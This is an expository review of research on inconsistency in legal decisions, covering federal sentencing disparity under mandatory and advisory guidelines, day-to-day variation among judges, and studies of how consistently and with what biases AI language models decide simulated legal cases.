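Many of the judges were harsh in some cases and lenient in others, so differences in their overall severity cannot fully explain the variation. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges' sentences in 13 of the cases, from 1 for the most severe to 50 for the most lenient. The middle rank was 25.5, and 29 of the 50 judges had averages within three places of it. But 26 of those 29 gave one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in at least one other. One judge with an average rank of 27 gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the most lenient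 in another.

Only two judges were consistently severe, and only one was consistently lenient. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that removing these judges would not substantially reduce disparity. Their list of average ranks also allows a rough split between level noise and pattern noise. Differences between the judges' averages (level noise) account for about 18% of the variance in ranks, though some of that is chance, because each average covers only 13 cases. The remaining 82% or so is pattern noise, including any occasion noise.

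General severity played a larger role in *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), the study of 208 federal judges and sixteen imaginary offenders mentioned earlier. Interviewers gave each judge seven facts about a bank robbery or fraud and asked how long the offender should actually serve, which avoids the problem with parole. The average answer was seven years. Differences between the cases explained 45% of the variance in prison terms, and the judges' general severity explained 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, mostly judges reacting differently to the same fact. Their different views of robbery and fraud alone explained 11.7%, and those of a criminal record 4.8%.

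If all of the 34% counts as pattern noise, level noise made up 38% of the squared noise in this study, about twice its share in the 1974 experiment. This may be partly because the cases were less detailed. A judge who reads seven facts has less to weigh than one who reads a full presentence report, so judges have fewer ways to disagree.

Real sentences from northern California before the guidelines resemble the 1974 results. *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) cites an analysis of these sentences by the economist Joel Waldfogel. Differences in judges' general severity explained only 2.3% of the variation in sentences, while differences in how individual judges treated particular types of case explained another 9%. General severity, or level noise, therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variation that Waldfogel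 could trace to judges.

Some of the pattern noise seems to come from disagreement about what a sentence is for. Clancy and colleagues asked judges to name their main goal in some of the cases, and a majority named the same goal in only three of the sixteen. Where the choice of goal made a difference, judges who wanted to keep the offender from committing more crimes usually gave the longest prison terms, and those who wanted to rehabilitate the offender usually gave the shortest. A judge who hopes to reform young first offenders but sees no hope for repeat robbers will be lenient with the first group and harsh with the second. However, the judges named their goals after choosing the sentences, so some may have been rationalising.

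Partridge and Eldridge also tested whether settling disagreements about individual facts would narrow the range of sentences. In ten further cases, they gave half of the judges a version that differed in one respect, such as whether the offender was addicted to heroin, had pleaded guilty or had earlier convictions. The judges disagreed about how to treat some of these facts, but resolving the disagreements would hardly have narrowed the range, except possibly in the case of a special type of sentence for young offenders. A recommendation from a fictitious probation officer made no statistically significant difference either. Judges with at least five years on the federal bench also disagreed widely. To reduce this kind of disparity, a rule would have to govern how judges combined all the facts of a case.

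### What happened when the guidelines came in

The federal guidelines are meant to make sentences more consistent by using a grid of 258 cells. The judge calculates an offence level by adding and subtracting points for factors such as the amount of money or drugs, the injury to victims and the offender's role. A second score measures the offender's criminal record. The cell where the two scores meet gives a range of months in prison, and the top can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater. For example, a range that starts at 100 months can't go beyond 125.

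While the guidelines were mandatory, a judge could sentence below the range if the offender had helped to prosecute someone else and the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence. Otherwise, a judge could leave the range only if the case had some feature the guidelines did not adequately consider, and the judge had to explain this reason on the record and defend it on appeal.

Anderson and colleagues measured how differences between judges changed under the guidelines, using 77,201 cases from 26 federal court offices that appeared to assign cases to judges at random. They compared the average prison terms of judges in the same office, counting acquittals and dismissals as zero months. In 1986–87, just before the guidelines, two typical judges differed by about 17% of the average term, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months.

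The gap between judges fell faster as a percentage than in months because sentences were getting longer. The average term rose from 29 months to about 35, at which point a 17% gap would have been six months. The gap in months matters more to an offender, but the percentage is a better measure of whether judges have moved closer together because it allows for the general increase in sentences.

The guidelines may not account for the whole fall in the gap between judges. Anderson and colleagues' estimates imply that the gap had already narrowed by about 4 percentage points between 1984–85 and 1986–87, before the guidelines took effect. It then narrowed by about 6 points in the next two years and levelled off, which suggests that the guidelines helped.

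Hofer and colleagues used a different measure, the share of the variation in sentences that the judge's identity explained. They compared 254 judges in 1984–85 with 301 in 1994–95, across 41 cities, and found that this share fell significantly. They described the fall as "modest but meaningful" and uneven. Some types of case showed no improvement, and regional differences grew in some areas, particularly drug trafficking cases.

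An earlier study by Waldfogel instead found that disparity had grown in two of three cities. It measured how far the average judge in each city was from the city's average sentence. Between 1984–87 and 1988–90, that distance rose from 4.2 to 9.9 months in New Haven and from 5.8 to 10.4 months in Manhattan, and it barely changed in San Francisco. But many of the later cases still fell under the old law, and two of the three cities failed Hofer and colleagues' test for random assignment. The result also depended on the measure, because when Hofer and colleagues reanalysed the three cities using the share of variation, disparity had fallen in all of them. That measure gives extra weight to judges far from the average, so it can fall when a few extreme judges move towards the middle, even if others drift slightly apart. The two larger studies are better evidence, but neither shows a dramatic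 change in judges' averages.

The change in time served was probably smaller still. Before 1987 the parole board evened out some of the differences between judges, and according to Hofer and colleagues, its own guidelines had already reduced disparity in time served. The reform abolished parole. Comparing the sentences judges announced before and after the reform therefore overstates the effect of the sentencing guidelines on time served, because the parole board would have removed some of the differences anyway.

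These studies may miss the main effect of the guidelines, because they compare judges' averages, which measure level noise, whereas most of the disagreement in the 1974 experiment was pattern noise. If level noise made up a fifth of all squared noise and shrank in the proportion that Anderson and colleagues found, from 17 to 11, while pattern noise stayed the same, total noise would fall by only about 6%.

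Pattern noise probably fell, because the grid sets how much weight every judge gives to a criminal record or a quantity of drugs. If two judges place an offender in the same cell and stay within its range, their sentences can differ by no more than a quarter, or six months for short terms. In the extortion case of 1974, the longest sentence was almost seven times the shortest. Proving that pattern noise fell would require judges to sentence the same cases under both systems. Hofer and colleagues call the difference in averages the "tip of the iceberg" and treat it as an indicator of the disparity underneath.

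Judges could still disagree about which cell of the sentencing table applied to an offender, much as disability judges can disagree about which table to use. By the mid-1990s, sentencing judges were also going outside the guideline range in about three cases in ten, most often because the offender had helped the prosecution.

### What happened when the guidelines became advisory

*United States v. Booker* (2005) made the guidelines advisory. Judges still had to calculate the guideline range, but they had more freedom to sentence outside it, especially after further rulings in 2007. If the guidelines had been reducing disparity between judges, it should have grown again after these rulings.

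Ryan Scott's *Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity After Booker* (2010) found that the judge's effect on sentence length had doubled in Boston. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the three most lenient judges each averaged 25.5 months or less, and the two most severe each averaged 51.4 months or more. These figures describe the extremes of one courthouse rather than typical judges.

In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), which covers almost 400,000 defendants across the country, Crystal Yang found that differences between judges doubled after *Booker* gave them more discretion by making the guidelines advisory. Judges appointed after the ruling seemed to follow the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the mandatory system. In *Free at Last?* (2015), Yang found that the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences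 widened by almost two months after the ruling.

The Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges within each of 30 cities from 2005 to 2017. As judges got used to the new system, sentences in most of the cities depended more and more on which judge an offender drew. TRAC's *Seeing Justice Done* extends the comparison to 155 courthouses, with records up to the end of 2018. In TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, some courthouses with only two judges had larger differences than others with many more.

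Differences in sentencing between judges fell when the guidelines took effect and rose when they stopped being binding. Either change alone might have had another cause, such as a new mix of crimes or new judges, but it is harder to find another cause that would explain both. Together, the changes are good evidence that binding guidelines make judges' average sentences more alike, and that the same guidelines do so less well when they are only advisory.

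### Did discretion move to prosecutors?

Critics of the guidelines argue that they moved discretion from judges to prosecutors, who choose the charge. Anderson and colleagues give the example of two prosecutors who charge the same conduct differently, so that one defendant faces a mandatory ten years and the other gets five. Judges could often make up for an unusually harsh charge under the old system, but binding guidelines and mandatory minimums left them much less room to do so.

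Prosecutors also gained influence over sentences under the guidelines. Only they could ask for a lower sentence as a reward for cooperation, and the share of cases with such a reduction rose from less than 5% in 1989 to nearly 20% by 1994. Many plea agreements settled the facts that determine the guideline range. In a survey of chief probation officers, those in two-thirds of the responding districts said that guilty pleas often came with such agreements.

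Comparisons between judges can't detect most of the disparity that prosecutors cause. Random assignment spreads the cases of strict and lenient prosecutors evenly among judges, so differences between prosecutors cancel out in the judges' averages. The gap between judges could therefore shrink while two offenders who had done the same thing still got very different sentences. Anderson and colleagues say they did not try to measure disparity among prosecutors.

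Defenders of the guidelines can reply that prosecutors chose charges and made deals long before 1987. The guidelines also require judges to consider what the offender actually did, including some conduct outside the charge, which limits how much a prosecutor can change the sentence by changing the charge. This limit is weaker when the prosecution and defense agree on a version of the facts that suits them both. Without a measure of disparity between prosecutors before and after 1987, nobody can say how much of the reduction in disparity between judges was offset by more disparity between prosecutors.

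Sentences still varied between judges after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory. Yang (2014) found that prosecutors then appeared to bring mandatory minimum charges or not depending on which judge had the case. This can hide some of the difference between lenient and harsh judges if prosecutors bring harsher charges before the lenient ones, or add to it if they bring them before the harsh ones.

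### Mandatory minimums

From the mid-1980s Congress also passed laws that set high minimum sentences, including for nearly all drug offences. Drug cases made up about 40% of federal prosecutions by the late 1990s. Minimums narrow the gap between judges. Under a five-year minimum, a judge who would have given two years and one who would have given five must both give at least five. Some of the fall from 17% to 11% may therefore come from these laws rather than the guidelines.

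The minimums also make it harder to blame the guidelines for harsh sentences. Among defendants whose cases ended in conviction, acquittal or dismissal, the share sentenced to more than eight years in prison rose from 8% in 1986–87 to 11% in 1992–93, but both reforms were under way during that period. Judges can generally depart from the guidelines in an unusual case, but they can go below a mandatory minimum only for offenders who cooperate and for some minor, non-violent first offenders. Hofer and colleagues note that judges opposed the minimums even more strongly than the guidelines. A legislature could repeal the minimums and keep a sentencing grid, so it could pursue consistency without the harms the minimums cause.

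### Different cases treated alike

Another objection is that the guidelines give the same sentence to offenders who deserve different ones. John Lott and Jonathan Karpoff argued that white-collar offenders, besides going to prison, lose their reputations and future earnings, which judges could take into account before 1987. Under the guidelines, two offenders might serve the same prison term even though one was punished much more overall.

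Anderson and colleagues accept that sentencing may now be too uniform in some respects, but they treat this as a separate question from disparity between judges. Whether lost earnings should reduce a prison term depends on what punishment is for. If the guidelines are wrong to ignore lost earnings, the remedy could be to change the guidelines. If the choice went back to individual judges, some would allow for lost earnings and others would not.

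Cocaine sentencing was a more serious case because the rule itself was hard to defend. Federal law treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and every judge could apply that ratio with perfect consistency. Yet Hofer and colleagues cite research showing that the gap between Black and white offenders' average sentences grew largely because of the number of Black offenders sentenced for drug trafficking, especially in crack. The Sentencing Commission found no sufficient policy reason for the ratio and in 1995 proposed treating the two forms equally, but Congress rejected the change and did not reduce the ratio to 18 to 1 until 2010.

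Because the rule was written down, critics had a specific number to challenge. But the rule also kept a bad policy in force for more than two decades, when some judges would otherwise have sentenced crack offenders more leniently.

Hofer and colleagues discuss offenders who care for young children, a case with no obvious answer. Many people think a parent should be spared prison for the children's sake, even for a crime that would otherwise deserve it. A childless offender who committed the same crime might reasonably call that unfair. Before 1987, each judge decided whether having children counted. Guidelines can set one rule for every courtroom, but a commission or legislature must first decide whether having children should count.

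## Does the same person decide the same way on different days?

Having 50 judges sentence the same offender shows how much judges differ from one another, but not whether each judge would give the same sentence a week later. This day-to-day variation, called occasion noise, is the hardest kind of noise to observe. Researchers can run an AI system on the same file repeatedly, but a judge who sees a file twice may remember it and repeat the earlier answer. In ordinary work the same file rarely comes back, and when it does, for instance after an appeal, it usually comes with new evidence or instructions. Even when the Social Security Administration had disability files decided a second time, it gave them to new people, so the results combine occasion noise with differences between people.

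The evidence is therefore indirect. Some researchers test whether decisions change with an irrelevant influence that varies from day to day, such as the weather. Any one influence accounts for only part of occasion noise, so this method gives a minimum. Others compare the same person's decisions in similar cases. This tends to give too high a figure, because differences between the cases will justify some of the different outcomes.

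### The case before

In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) tested whether an immigration judge's last decision affects the next one, using 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 judges. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges generally hear them in the order they were filed, so the strength of one claim should not predict the strength of the next. The researchers adjusted for each judge's usual grant rate and last five decisions. They also adjusted for recent decisions by other judges in the same court, which would reflect a change in the court's caseload, such as a surge of refugees from a war.

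Judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum right after a grant than right after a refusal. The difference was 3.3 points when the judge was neither very strict nor very lenient with that kind of applicant and the two cases came up on the same day and were both affirmative or both defensive. After two grants in a row, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum than after two refusals. The effect was stronger when both applicants had the same nationality, and weaker among experienced judges.

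Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that, for example, a coin is more likely to land heads after several tails. A judge who has just granted two claims may expect the next to be weak and so read it less favorably. The data also can't rule out that an ordinary claim looks worse after a strong one. The results fit less well with judges keeping to a private quota, because the most recent decision mattered more than the one before it, even when the number of recent grants was the same.

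The share of decisions that the effect changes is

share changed = 2 × effect × grant rate × (1 − grant rate)

This comes to 1.6% of decisions in the group with the 3.3-point effect. For all the judges, with an effect of 0.5 points and an average grant rate of 29%, it is 0.2%, or about one decision in 500.

An experiment with loan officers in India makes it less likely that a hidden pattern in the order of asylum cases produced the result. The officers reviewed real loan files in random order. When they earned the same for approving a bad loan as a good one, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the one before. When their pay depended on accuracy, the effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. Officials with a reason to concentrate on each case may therefore be less prone to this kind of inconsistency.

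### Football and the weather

Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, studied 9,234 young first offenders sentenced by 209 Louisiana judges between 1996 and 2012. They compared sentences with the results of Louisiana State University's football team, which has a devoted following in the state. In the week after the team lost a game that the betting market had predicted it would win by at least four points, sentences were about 32 days longer than after an expected win. That is 6% of the average 514-day sentence.

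Several checks support a link with the judges' mood. The effect was stronger among judges who had been undergraduates at the university, and neither other teams' surprise results nor the following week's game had a similar effect. However, the team had only 14 such losses, and judges imposed 781 of the sentences in the weeks after them. The losses also had no detectable effect on whether judges chose custody or probation.

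Even if the estimate is exactly right, football accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance in sentence length, since it added only 32 days to 781 of the 9,234 sentences. Most of the rest reflects differences between offences, offenders and judges, but many other passing influences that nobody has measured could also contribute.

The evidence on temperature is weaker. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, reported that immigration judges made 6.55% fewer decisions in the applicant's favour (a drop of about 1.1 percentage points) when the day was 10°F warmer, although they worked in air-conditioned buildings.

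Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found errors in the original paper's data. The weather readings covered daytime hours in Greenwich Mean Time rather than the court's local time, and the court in Arlington, Virginia, had been given readings from Arlington, Texas. The data also counted withdrawn applications as refusals. Correcting the errors reduced the estimated effect of temperature by two-thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Spamann extended the data from 2000–2004 to 1990–2019, judges appeared slightly more generous on warm days.

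Heyes and Saberian (2022) replied in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, accepting several of the corrections but calling their main results "qualitatively unchanged". This was true only because they now excluded Chinese applicants, arguing that a special law governed many of those claims. Roodman (2025) reviewed the dispute in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* and sided with Spamann. If the law had left judges little discretion over Chinese claims, their grant rates for those claims should have been similar, but the rates varied as widely for Chinese applicants as for others.

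Roodman also rechecked a finding that California's parole board released fewer prisoners on warm days. In the corrected data for 2012–15, a rise of 10°F lowered the chance of parole by 3.6 percentage points. In 2016–19 the drop was 0.4 points, which could easily be random variation. Studies of criminal courts elsewhere disagree. Roodman cites one from Australia that found essentially no effect of heat, and others from Texas and India that found harsher decisions in hot weather. Heat may affect decisions in some courts, but the asylum data give no good reason to think it affects asylum decisions.

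### The hungry judges

The best-known study of occasion noise is by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011), who analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The boards worked in three sessions a day, separated by a late-morning snack and lunch. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then default to refusing parole.

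This explanation holds only if the cases late in a session are as strong as those at the start. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that the order was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners won 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Switching from represented to unrepresented prisoners would alone lower the success rate by about 20 percentage points, much less than the observed drop. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted after they adjusted for representation, but they did not report whether it was as steep.

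*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) showed that the timing of breaks could produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Suppose a judge who never tires has five minutes left before a break and starts a case only if it will fit. In Glöckner's simulation, 12% of the cases that deserve parole would fit, compared with 46% of those that don't. If 36% of all prisoners deserve parole, the judge will grant it in only about 13% of the cases started in those five minutes. The longer cases move to the beginning of the next session, where they raise the rate of favourable rulings.

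The original analysis also left out the last 5% of cases in each session, which makes the decline steeper. Glöckner estimates that these two features could produce a drop of 15 to 45 points. The larger drops depend on judges being able to guess how long the next case will take, which Danziger and colleagues doubted. But leaving out the last cases produced a drop of about 15 points even when the simulated judge could not do this, because the case that runs past the time limit is more likely to be a favourable one. Neither feature easily explains the high success rate at the start of the day, which was about 65%, compared with about 45% at the start of the simulated sessions.

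The finding that favourable rulings were more common early in a session still holds. Tiredness or hunger may have contributed, but there is no reliable estimate of how much. Danziger and colleagues did not have permission to share the data, so nobody else could separate the possible causes. The 65-point drop is not a reliable measure of occasion noise.

### Are the published effects too large?

Published estimates of this kind are probably too high on average. Glöckner cites a large project that repeated published psychology experiments and found that the original effects were about twice as large as the replicated ones. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, and researchers can choose among many influences, samples and statistical adjustments. Roodman concludes that such filtering is the only viable explanation for the original temperature result.

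Filtering exaggerates effects most when there is little data. The standard error of the football estimate is about 13 days, so only an estimate of about 26 days or more is statistically significant. If the true effect were 10 days, a study of this size would reach significance only if its estimate were at least 2.6 times the true effect. A repeat of the study in another state would be more likely to find a smaller effect than a larger one, though this does not show that Eren and Mocan's estimate is wrong.

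The asylum sequence effect is more credible, because it is based on far more decisions and Chen and colleagues found similar effects among loan officers and baseball umpires. But the often-quoted estimates of 3.3 and 5.5 percentage points come from the conditions in which the effect was strongest. The full-sample estimate of 0.5 points is a better guide to a typical case.

### Similar cases before the same magistrate

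Studies that test one influence at a time would miss most occasion noise if it came from many small causes. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead compared similar cases, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates either released a defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or set cash bail.

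Manchanda and colleagues looked for simple rules that would predict each magistrate's decisions from details in the court's records, such as the defendant's age and earlier warrants. They set aside the decisions that none of a magistrate's best-fitting rules could predict, about 18% of the total. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a short series of yes-or-no questions reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions, but the questions differed between magistrates.

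They then took a case, found a similar one before the same magistrate and another before a different magistrate, and repeated this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. Similar cases had the same outcome about 76% of the time before the same magistrate and about 55% of the time before different ones.

The other 24% does not measure occasion noise, because cases that look alike in the records can differ in ways that matter. In two family assault cases with similar records, a man who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle got a personal bond, while a man who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby did not. Manchanda and colleagues also read the paperwork for 100 of the decisions they had set aside. All 100 traced to an error in the data or to facts missing from it, such as charges in another county.

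That check shows how easily incomplete records can make a reasonable decision look arbitrary. But written reasons don't rule out that the magistrate would have decided differently on another day, because a magistrate in an unusually harsh mood would also have written them down. Setting aside the unpredictable decisions may even have hidden some occasion noise, since in those decisions a magistrate departed from his or her usual pattern.

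The two percentages are also hard to interpret separately. Manchanda and colleagues compare them with 50%, the agreement expected by chance if both outcomes were equally likely. But magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so two cases drawn at random would have the same outcome about 71% of the time. The 76% is only slightly higher than that, and the 55% is lower. One possible reason the 55% is lower is that every pair of magistrates counted equally, which would give extra weight to any magistrates who had few cases but granted more bonds.

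The gap between the two figures is more informative. Similar cases ended differently 24% of the time when the same magistrate decided both and 45% of the time when different magistrates did, so changing the magistrate added 21 percentage points. If the whole 24% were occasion noise, it would make up slightly more than half of the squared noise (24 out of 45). If half of it came from real differences between the cases, those 12 points would be subtracted from both figures, and occasion noise would make up a little over a third (12 out of 33). These shares are rough because Manchanda and colleagues set aside some decisions and the magistrates' caseloads differed somewhat.

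In asylum cases, the known temporary influences on a judge's decisions are small compared with the differences between judges. The sequence effect is between 0.5 and 5.5 percentage points. TRAC put the typical gap between the strictest and most lenient judges in the same court at more than 56 points in 2016. Even two randomly chosen New York judges in Fischman's data differed by about 29 points on average.

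Occasion noise as a whole could still be much larger than the sequence effect. Norris's Canadian results and the Harris County figures are both consistent with occasion noise making up a third or more of all noise, but neither study had the same person decide the same case twice. Differences between people are better established than occasion noise and probably larger.

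## How consistent are AI systems given legal cases to decide?

A researcher who wants to measure an AI system's occasion noise can simply submit the same file to it a hundred times. The system's answer can also vary for other reasons, each with a rough human counterpart:

| What changes | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same file goes to the same model again) | One judge deciding on different days (occasion noise) |
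| The wording of the question or instructions | The way a lawyer or a form presents a case |
| A fact that the law treats as irrelevant | A judge swayed by the same fact |
| The model | The judge who happens to get the case (level noise and pattern noise) |
| The version of the model | New judges, or new instructions to the existing ones |

An AI system can give the same answer every time it is asked the same question, but a different answer when the question is reworded. Someone who calls a system consistent may have tested only one of these two kinds of consistency.

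### Scoring formulas

A fixed scoring formula always gives the same result for the same case because it involves no random choice. Suppose a bail formula adds two points for each missed court date and three if the defendant is under 25, and recommends jail at six points or more. A 22-year-old who has missed two court dates always scores seven, so the formula always recommends jail.

But someone had to choose this formula, and others may have been just as accurate. Suppose another formula leaves out age and gives more weight to missed court dates, and each formula is wrong about 200 of 1,000 defendants. When the outcome is yes or no, the two formulas disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong. They would disagree on no one if all their mistakes coincided, and on 400 defendants if none did. If they share 120 of their 200 mistakes, they disagree on 160 defendants, whose liberty then depends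 on which of two equally accurate formulas was chosen. Statisticians call this predictive multiplicity.

Defendants would never see that equally accurate formulas disagree, because the court uses only one. Disagreement between two judges may show in their grant rates, but a rejected formula has no record of decisions to compare. An agency can still find the disagreement by running several of these formulas on the same past cases and counting the people whose results change.

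### The same question twenty times

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible continuation, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable one. At a temperature of 0 it should always pick the most probable one, and so always give the same answer to the same question.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found that models often give different answers when asked the same hard legal question repeatedly. They took 500 US federal appeals in which one of the three judges had dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarised the facts and the best arguments for each side, and changed the names because the models had probably seen the original opinions in training. They then asked three models from late 2024 which party should win, 20 times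 per question, at a temperature of 0. The third column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Model | Questions on which it gave both answers | Chance that two runs disagree | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 1–6% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4–23% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 5–27% | 46% |

The second column overstates the problem for a typical litigant. If a model favours one party in 19 runs and the other in one, it has given both answers, but two runs drawn at random would disagree only 10% of the time. With a 10–10 split, they would disagree 53% of the time. The third column gives the range of disagreement rates, from every unstable question splitting 19–1 to every one splitting 10–10. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are probably in the lower part of their ranges, because on many of their unstable questions only a few runs differed from the majority.

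Nobody outside the companies can say for certain why the answers change at a temperature of 0. One possible cause is that computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two possible next words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. The companies also spread requests over many machines, which may not all do the arithmetic identically.

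A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. In one commercial speech case, answers from the same model differed on whether a restriction went further than necessary.

The judges in these cases had disagreed too. In a two-to-one split, two of the three pairs of judges disagree, or 67%. That rate isn't a fair human baseline, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose the cases because they had dissents. For the same reason, the models' results are weak evidence of how stable the models would be in routine cases.

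An agency could reduce this variation by running each file several times and taking the most common answer. Yagubyan (2026) measured how many runs that might take in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of responses to general tasks such as writing and coding, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same pair. A majority vote needed an average of 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Many legal files might need fewer runs, because the study used responses that were deliberately close in quality and set the temperature to 1.

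No court could ask a judge to decide a claim 11 times, so this kind of noise is much easier to reduce in AI than in people. But a majority vote can hide how close a case was. If 26 of 50 runs favour an applicant, the system reports a grant, and the applicant's opponent cannot tell that the result was nearly a tie unless the agency publishes the count.

### When the law gives a clear answer

Models can be far more consistent than judges when a question has a clear legal answer. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. The case was a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision was consistent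 with precedent.

The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and the sympathetic portrayal did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did, and changing the instructions did not make GPT-4o decide like the judges. The result for the judges is imprecise because only about eight of them saw each of the four versions, if they were spread evenly.

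In a second experiment, Posner and Saran asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, and 61 judges to choose which of two states' laws governed a claim about a car accident. GPT-5 followed the governing law in 100% of its answers, and the judges did so in 52% of theirs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. If the judges' 52% applied to every version of the case, two judges drawn at random would have disagreed about half the time, which is the maximum for a large group choosing between two options.

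Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT would make a better judge. They argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, 2025). In an April 2026 lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. Some versions of the car accident case also involved a flexible standard, so decisions that Posner and Saran counted as errors in those versions might have been legitimate uses of discretion.

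This is a good argument for letting judges depart from rules, but a poor defence of the 52%. In any particular case, either the judges who followed the rule or those who departed from it were wrong, depending on whether following it would be unjust. Discretion is a strength only if judges tend to use it in the same cases, and these judges split almost evenly.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar contrast in a larger set of experiments, with about 50,000 decisions on six kinds of hypothetical case. Decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied far less than those by laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Because such a comparison uses many people but only a few models that each answer many times, it mostly compares all the variation in human decisions with the variation in one model's repeated answers. This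 is the right comparison for an agency that would replace a hundred officials with one model, since applicants would face only that model. It does not show that a hundred different models would agree with each other more than a hundred people would.

### Changing the instructions

The low variation in the models' decisions in Katz and Zamir's experiments depended on keeping the instructions the same. The models largely ignored whether the result was just when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice. People balanced law and justice. An official could therefore change the results of a whole class of cases by changing one sentence of an AI system's instructions, even though each version would produce very consistent decisions. By contrast, requiring the models to give reasons, or supplying precedents, had little effect.

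Smaller changes to the instructions also matter. In a 2024 insurance case, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom consulted AI models about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. According to *Prompting from the bench* (2026), one of his questions was "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" A judge could just as reasonably ask whether a trampoline is landscaping, and would have no obvious way to choose between the answers if they conflicted. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues found that models' judgments about the meaning of legal wording were unstable and could shift with subtle changes to the prompt.

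In Yagubyan's tests, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tried. Running the model more often would not solve this, because each wording has its own majority verdict. An agency can make decisions uniform by using the same wording for everybody, but its choice of wording may still determine the outcome of some cases.

Research that Wills cites found that the order of evidence can influence legal professionals, including judges. A fair test would therefore vary how cases are presented to both people and models.

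### Changing a fact that should not matter

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant facts affect the sentences that models give. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases where the detail could legally matter, as a defendant's occupation could in a bribery case.

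Across 15 models at a temperature of 0, changing a single detail altered the output in over 15% of documents on average, though Hu and colleagues also give the figure as around 18%. This measures sensitivity to facts. Measuring variation between runs would require submitting the same document twice. Some of the 15% may still come from that variation, since a model that gives different answers to the same document will sometimes answer two versions of it differently for reasons unrelated to the altered detail. The measure does not subtract such changes, and it counts every change equally, so a sentence that rises from 36 to 37 months counts as much as one that doubles.

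If these changes were random, they would tend to cancel out over many documents. Hu and colleagues tested this by estimating the average effect of 96 altered details on sentence length, always comparing versions of the same document. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about five significant effects among the 96. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly more than that. Where sex or household registration had an effect, female defendants generally received shorter sentences and a rural registration tended to mean longer ones. Earlier research had found both patterns among human decision-makers.

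Part of the variation is therefore bias rather than noise, and taking the most common of 11 answers would not remove it. Raising the temperature to 1 made the outputs change more often but reduced the number of details with a significant effect, probably because the extra randomness hid the biases. A noisier model can thus look fairer in a test for statistically significant bias.

These results can be reconciled with Posner and Saran's finding that sympathy for a war criminal did not affect GPT-4o's decision. Posner and Saran varied one irrelevant feature of one appeal, while Hu and colleagues varied 65 kinds of detail. A prison term measured in months can also show a slight influence that would rarely change a yes-or-no decision.

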